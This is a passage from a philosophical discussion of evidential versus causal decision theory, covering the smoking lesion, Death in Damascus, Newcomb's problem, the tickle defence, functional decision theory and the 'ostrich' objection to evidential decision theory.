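Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, shows that the details of Huttegger's model matter for some problems but not for those like the smoking lesion. There, smoking and not smoking have equal EDT value when the gap between the conditional credences equals the value of smoking divided by the badness of cancer, here 1/100. Any process that closes the gap must pass this point, whatever its speed or route, after which EDT recommends smoking.

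In Death in Damascus, Death tells Tereza, who is in Damascus, that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already chosen to wait in either Damascus or Aleppo, based on a reliable prediction of where she will be. Survival adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. Under ordinary EDT, she should stay, because she will probably die either way and staying avoids the loss of 1. CDT's recommendation is unstable, because the more confident she is that she will stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. James Joyce's version of CDT, which includes deliberation, settles on fleeing with a probability of 0.474.

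In Huttegger's model, Tereza has one credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and another that he is there given that she flees. Staying and fleeing have equal value when these two credences add up to 0.9. If they approach each other at the same rate, their sum never changes, so her starting credences determine what she does. For example, if she starts with credences of 0.01 and 0.99, the sum is 1 and she stays. Khan finds that Tereza reaches Joyce's answer only under very specific assumptions, and concludes that the metatickle approach has not reconciled EDT with CDT.

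Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, had already made a related criticism. Suppose you want some popcorn but are nearly sure the cinema has sold out. You also believe that a subliminal message flashes on the screen when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that you will go to the counter only if the message influences you. Going would be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going. Sobel grants Eells that deliberation would eventually remove the correlation. But as you become more confident that you will go, you also become more confident that there is popcorn. You end up nearly sure that there is popcorn whether you go or not, and EDT still recommends going.

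An evidentialist could object that your leaning towards going is no evidence of popcorn, because it comes from a calculation and not from the message. Ahmed's fallback argument relies on the same kind of point about reasons. In any case, neither Sobel's example nor Khan's undermines the defence of smoking, which requires EDT to give the right answer in medical cases but not to agree with CDT everywhere. Going for popcorn is better only if there is popcorn, and fleeing is better only if Death is in Damascus, but smoking is better whether or not Susan has the lesion. Once her choice gives her no evidence about the lesion, EDT recommends smoking however likely she thinks the lesion is.

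### When deliberation leaves the correlation in place

The weak point of Huttegger's model, as a defence of Ahmed's premise, is that it assumes, without showing, that deliberation will give Susan the knowledge she needs. Huttegger accepts that it sometimes won't, for instance if she believes that a predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does.

Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", which would require her choice to depend only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. She thinks something else is influencing her, and Huttegger regards decision theory as best suited to agents who aren't in that position. This may deal with people whose choices have hidden causes, but not with Lewis's self-deceivers. Their choices may depend entirely on their beliefs and desires, but they can't tell what those desires are,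 and Huttegger's model assumes that they can. Huttegger borrows Robert Stalnaker's reply that people may have unconscious beliefs about their unconscious beliefs, but this helps Susan only if the unconscious knowledge affects the credences she acts on.

More recent work gives some reason to think that a correlation could survive deliberation. Neal argues that someone could build a version of Newcomb's problem with present-day technology, using ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose. The predictor would be far from perfect, but accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Neal defines the problem to exclude a tickle, so if such a setup is feasible, participants' choices would still be evidence about the box however carefully they examined their own leanings. A medical version would need a lesion that still made smoking more likely among people who had learned everything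 about themselves that deliberation could reveal.

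## Whether smoking is right if the correlation remains

Suppose the lesion changes only how Susan gets from her beliefs and desires to a decision, not the beliefs and desires themselves. Susan has thought about her motives for as long as she likes and knows them completely. Half of the people whose motives match hers have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% decide to smoke, compared with 20% of those who don't. As before, the lesion always causes cancer, cancer has a utility of −100, and smoking has a utility of +1.

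Susan's credence in the lesion is then 0.8 given that she decides to smoke and 0.2 given that she decides to abstain. EDT assigns −79 to smoking and −20 to abstaining, while CDT assigns −49 and −50. Ahmed's first premise is false in this case, so the tickle defence doesn't apply and EDT does recommend abstaining. Redescribing the option as trying to smoke doesn't help, because the correlation is with the decision.

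### Coherent cases and realistic cases

For a causalist, this one case is enough to count against EDT. A theory of rational choice should cover every decision a person could coherently face, and Susan still can't do anything about her lesion. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz likewise holds that EDT is in trouble if it gives clearly bad advice in any scenario we can coherently entertain, however unlikely.

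*Egan and Agents* explains why the advice is bad without simply appealing to intuition. EDT gives the lesion a credence of 0.8 when evaluating smoking and 0.2 when evaluating abstaining, but Susan's choice doesn't affect whether she has it. If she has the lesion, the lower credence makes abstaining look too good, and if she doesn't, the higher one makes smoking look too bad. She knows she is making one of these mistakes, but not which. The paper suggests using the same credence for both acts, for example the average. In its chocolate example, this changes the values of eating and abstaining from −89 and −20 to −54 and −55.

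An evidentialist can reply that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove, because it holds the lesion fixed and varies the act, which is how CDT compares options. EDT instead compares what Susan should expect on learning that she has smoked with what she should expect on learning that she has abstained, and those expectations differ. The paper admits that its argument goes beyond the premises of EDT.

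Ahmed's challenge, by contrast, is to find a realistic case in which EDT is clearly wrong, and the only realistic disagreements he accepts between EDT and causal decision theory are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his version, Alice and Bob can each take or leave $1,000, and each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. If Alice has credence p that Bob will choose as she does, whichever option she chooses, the EDT value of leaving the money is 1,000,000p and that of taking it is 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000. Leaving it has the higher EDT value whenever p is above 0.5005.

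Such a weak correlation is easy to believe in, because Alice needs only some reason to think that Bob is like her, not a predictor. Bob may resemble her in how he reasons as well as in what he wants, so the correlation can remain even when she knows her own desires.

Schwarz thinks even Newcomb's original problem is less exotic than Ahmed suggests, because you only have to believe that someone has predicted your choice. Imagine you have swallowed a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter offers you a transparent box containing $10 and an opaque one containing either $1,000 or nothing, and any winnings go to charity. She says you faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill, and that she put the $1,000 in the opaque box today only if you took that box alone yesterday. You have seen her do this successfully with other people, though they could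 be paid actors. Schwarz expects that many people would be more than 80% confident that she was telling the truth. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection that Ahmed edited, suggests that realistic cases might also arise in monetary policy and first-past-the-post elections.

None of these examples meets Ahmed's challenge, because it isn't obvious that one-boxing, or leaving the money, is a mistake. Schwarz's revised lesion case comes closer, especially in the version with chocolate and a headache.

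Whether the cases must be realistic depends on what Ahmed is trying to show. He argues that EDT is simpler than CDT because it doesn't need information about causes. If the question is whether that information ever improves a real decision, he is right to ask for realistic cases. But the smoking lesion objection is about what makes a choice rational, and Schwarz is right that realism doesn't matter there. If abstaining is irrational for the Susan described above, the objection stands even though nobody like her exists.

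### Accepting that Susan should abstain

Some evidentialists deny that abstaining is irrational in such a case. The online discussion *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* includes the argument that if a gene is correlated with the decision to smoke, and not just with a preference for smoking, the problem is like Newcomb's, so anyone who would take one box should, to be consistent, not smoke.

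In *Did EDT get it right all along?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Treutlein (2017) tries to make this conclusion attractive with the Coin Flip Creation problem. You face the usual two boxes. Omega, a flawless predictor that never lies, tells you that it created you and flipped a coin on the day you were born. If the coin landed heads, Omega made you someone who would take one box in this problem, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it landed tails, Omega made you someone who would take both, and left the opaque box empty. You don't know how Omega fixed your choice. It may have given you a particular decision theory, or just added a rule to an otherwise ordinary brain.

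If you take one box, you can be certain that the coin landed heads and you are rich. EDT values taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000. CDT recommends taking both, because you can't affect the coin. Like the lesion, the coin influences your choice and, separately, the outcome you care about, and it doesn't simulate your reasoning. Treutlein still expects many people to want to take one box. If taking one box is right, it is hard to see why Susan should smoke, since her lesion influences her decision in the same way.

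Treutlein's opponents reply that the coin has already determined the choice. A commenter imagines three gurus who teach CDT, EDT and a third theory respectively. Each guru raises one child created after heads and one created after tails. Whatever the guru teaches, the heads child takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and the tails child takes both and gets $1,000. The average is $500,500 for each theory, so learning EDT doesn't make a child more likely to get the million. *No, EDT did not get it right all along*, a later LessWrong post, concludes that this isn't a proper decision problem. The coin also determines which decision procedure you use, so you can't sensibly ask which one to use.

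Treutlein had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that physics determines everyone's choices, including in Newcomb's problem, and we still deliberate. And if Omega can fix what the children do, it can also fix which gurus they find convincing. But a choice that has causes is different from one that no argument could change. A commenter on the later post points out that we normally imagine giving advice to an agent who could follow it, and Omega's creations can't follow advice that conflicts with the coin.

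Treutlein says the correlation needn't be perfect. A weaker correlation would leave room for advice, but it would also make the case more like the smoking lesion, where most people think the causalist is right. Much of the example's appeal seems to come from the certainty of becoming rich, and that certainty also makes it doubtful that there is anything to decide.

Another commenter objected to the medical conclusion, accusing Treutlein of telling patients to choose treatments based on confounded correlations (those that come from a common cause) instead of the treatments' effects. The commenter also noted that one could just as easily start from the premise that smoking is right and reject EDT for recommending the opposite. To make the argument convincing, Treutlein would have to show that EDT is best for patients in situations without Omega.

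This objection is too broad if it is about ordinary patients. In the comments, Treutlein says that an EDT agent who knows about a study, unlike the people in it, may no longer belong to the group the study describes. EDT would then recommend smoking. The objection does apply to patients like Susan, described above, for whom smoking and cancer remain correlated given everything she knows, since persuading all such patients to abstain wouldn't prevent any cases of cancer.

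### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends both smoking and taking one box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a person's way of deciding as a mathematical function from beliefs and goals to actions. To work out which output of that function would lead to the best outcome, the agent imagines how each output would change everything that depends on it, including other people's accurate models of the function.

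They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, you can expect the other to show it too, although they don't affect each other. Newcomb's predictor has, in effect, run your calculation in advance. When you imagine deciding to take one box, you should therefore imagine that the predictor predicted this and filled the opaque box.

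A lesion contains no model of Susan's reasoning, so when she imagines her decision function producing "smoke" instead of "abstain", she should leave the probability of cancer unchanged. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. Smoking is $1,000 better whatever the probability of cancer, so functional decision theory (FDT) recommends it even if Susan doesn't know her own motives.

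They support the distinction with a point that causalists can accept. Before Newcomb's predictor makes its prediction, a follower of CDT would sign a binding agreement to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill that box. The same person would refuse to sign an agreement not to smoke, because signing would not prevent cancer.

FDT is harder to apply than this suggests. Logic fixes a function's output for a given input, so imagining a different output means imagining something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such reasoning. In their example, the lesion makes people love smoking. If a lesion instead changed the decision procedure itself, it would be less clear what to hold fixed. In the comments on Treutlein's post, one reader argues that FDT recommends taking both boxes in the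 Coin Flip Creation problem. Another argues that a related theory favours taking one box, because an agent who decides against its programming can't exist in the world where Omega gave it that programming.

Even if FDT gets these cases right, that doesn't vindicate Ahmed. FDT gives the combination of answers he wants, but by rejecting the idea that an act's news value is what matters.

### Whether the defence also recommends taking both boxes

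Ahmed's position looks unstable because the tickle defence may also apply to Newcomb's problem. If Susan's knowledge of her motives stops her choice from being evidence about the lesion, your knowledge of your motives might stop your choice from being evidence about the prediction. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes. Eells accepted this result, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that his defence produces a version of EDT that recommends both smoking and taking two boxes.

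Ahmed can't accept that smoking is right if the correlation remains, because in chapter 7 of his book he defends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He argues that one-boxers end up richer on average. In a review of the book, Paul Weirich gives the usual causalist reply that a situation can reward irrational choices.

Ahmed also supports one-boxing with a case called Betting on the Past. Alice must take one of two bets on a proposition, P, which is true just if earlier events cause her to choose Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if not. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if not. Alice is confident that her choice is free but also determined. CDT recommends Bet 1, which is $9 better whether or not P is true. But she should expect to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and to win $1 if she takes Bet 2, so EDT recommends Bet 2. Alice can't remove the correlation here by knowing her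 own desires, because P is about the choice itself.

An evidentialist can both smoke and take one box only if motives screen off the lesion but not the prediction. Suppose a predictor knew only your beliefs and desires, and filled the opaque box if most people who shared them took one box. If you knew your own motives, your choice would give you no further evidence about the box, and EDT would recommend taking both. Newcomb's predictor must therefore distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers even among people whose motives seem the same to them. With the standard prizes, it only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time within that group, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike.

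This seems to conflict with the claim that a rational person's choice depends only on her beliefs and desires. If her choice depends only on those, it is unclear what is left for the predictor to detect. A possible answer is that she can know her motives without yet knowing what they will lead her to do. The predictor may have already worked that out, in which case her choice is evidence of what it found. The lesion is different because Susan can know how common it is among people with her motives before she works out what she will do, and working it out doesn't change that figure.

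Ahmed's fallback argument also fails to carry over to Newcomb's problem. Someone who abstains because smoking would be bad news learns that she tends to follow EDT, which is normally no evidence about whether she has the lesion. Someone who takes one box for the same kind of reason learns the same about himself, but in his case it is excellent evidence about what the predictor expected. Price's argument fails to carry over for a similar reason. As *Egan and Agents* notes, one-boxers don't divide into groups by motive, as people who abstain from chocolate do, so their general rate of success applies to you.

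This distinction allows Ahmed to recommend smoking in the ordinary lesion case, but not in the case at the start of this section. There, the 80% and 20% figures describe people with Susan's motives, so she can't dismiss them as describing people unlike her. Abstainers in her group do better on average, just as one-boxers do. If that is a good reason to take one box, it seems an equally good reason for her to abstain.

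The distinction also makes it risky for Ahmed to rely on deliberation to supply Susan's self-knowledge. Huttegger's model was designed for Newcomb's problem, where closing the gap between the conditional credences leads an EDT agent to take both boxes. Ahmed would need deliberation to close the gap for the lesion but not for the prediction. He could appeal to Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem, which rules out a tickle. But then deliberation doesn't remove such correlations in general, and he has to show that it does in the medical cases.

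### Paying for better news

Lewis charged that EDT commends an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, conclude that he was right, but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it. FDT also recommends taking one box, but because of what it counts as under the agent's control, not because one-boxing is good news.

They offer a different case, in which captors flip a fair coin and will release John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds and sees a coloured light in each. The light is normally green with 90% probability after heads and red with 90% probability after tails. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each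 time he saw red. He now sees red and doesn't know which round it is.

If John doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. Paying is evidence that he would also have paid in an earlier round, so the red light he sees may be one that he rigged, which makes it weaker evidence of tails. In a version where the lights also differ in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason after memory loss, his credence in torture is about 0.867 if he pays. He cares far more about avoiding torture than about a dollar, so EDT recommends paying. But paying doesn't affect the coin, and CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the money.

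The tickle defence doesn't help here. John's evidence comes from his certainty that his choices match, so even if he notices that he is inclined to pay, deciding not to would still be evidence that he never pays. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that EDT would probably give a different verdict if it also required a choice to look best on the supposition that one had made it. Ahmed's version of EDT doesn't include this requirement, and Isaacs and Levinstein reject it, partly because it sometimes rules out every option.

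Ahmed's argument for one-boxing also counts against EDT in this case, because people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and they are poorer. In a later book, *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), Ahmed prefers to call a theory ostrich-like only if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend the pill, but they think paying for a less informative light is a mistake whatever we call it.

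Ahmed could object that nobody will ever face these captors, but the case doesn't require an exotic predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein say that memory loss isn't necessary either if John has a twin who is sure to choose as he does. The correlation between the twins' choices is a stronger version of the correlation between similar people that Ahmed accepts as realistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
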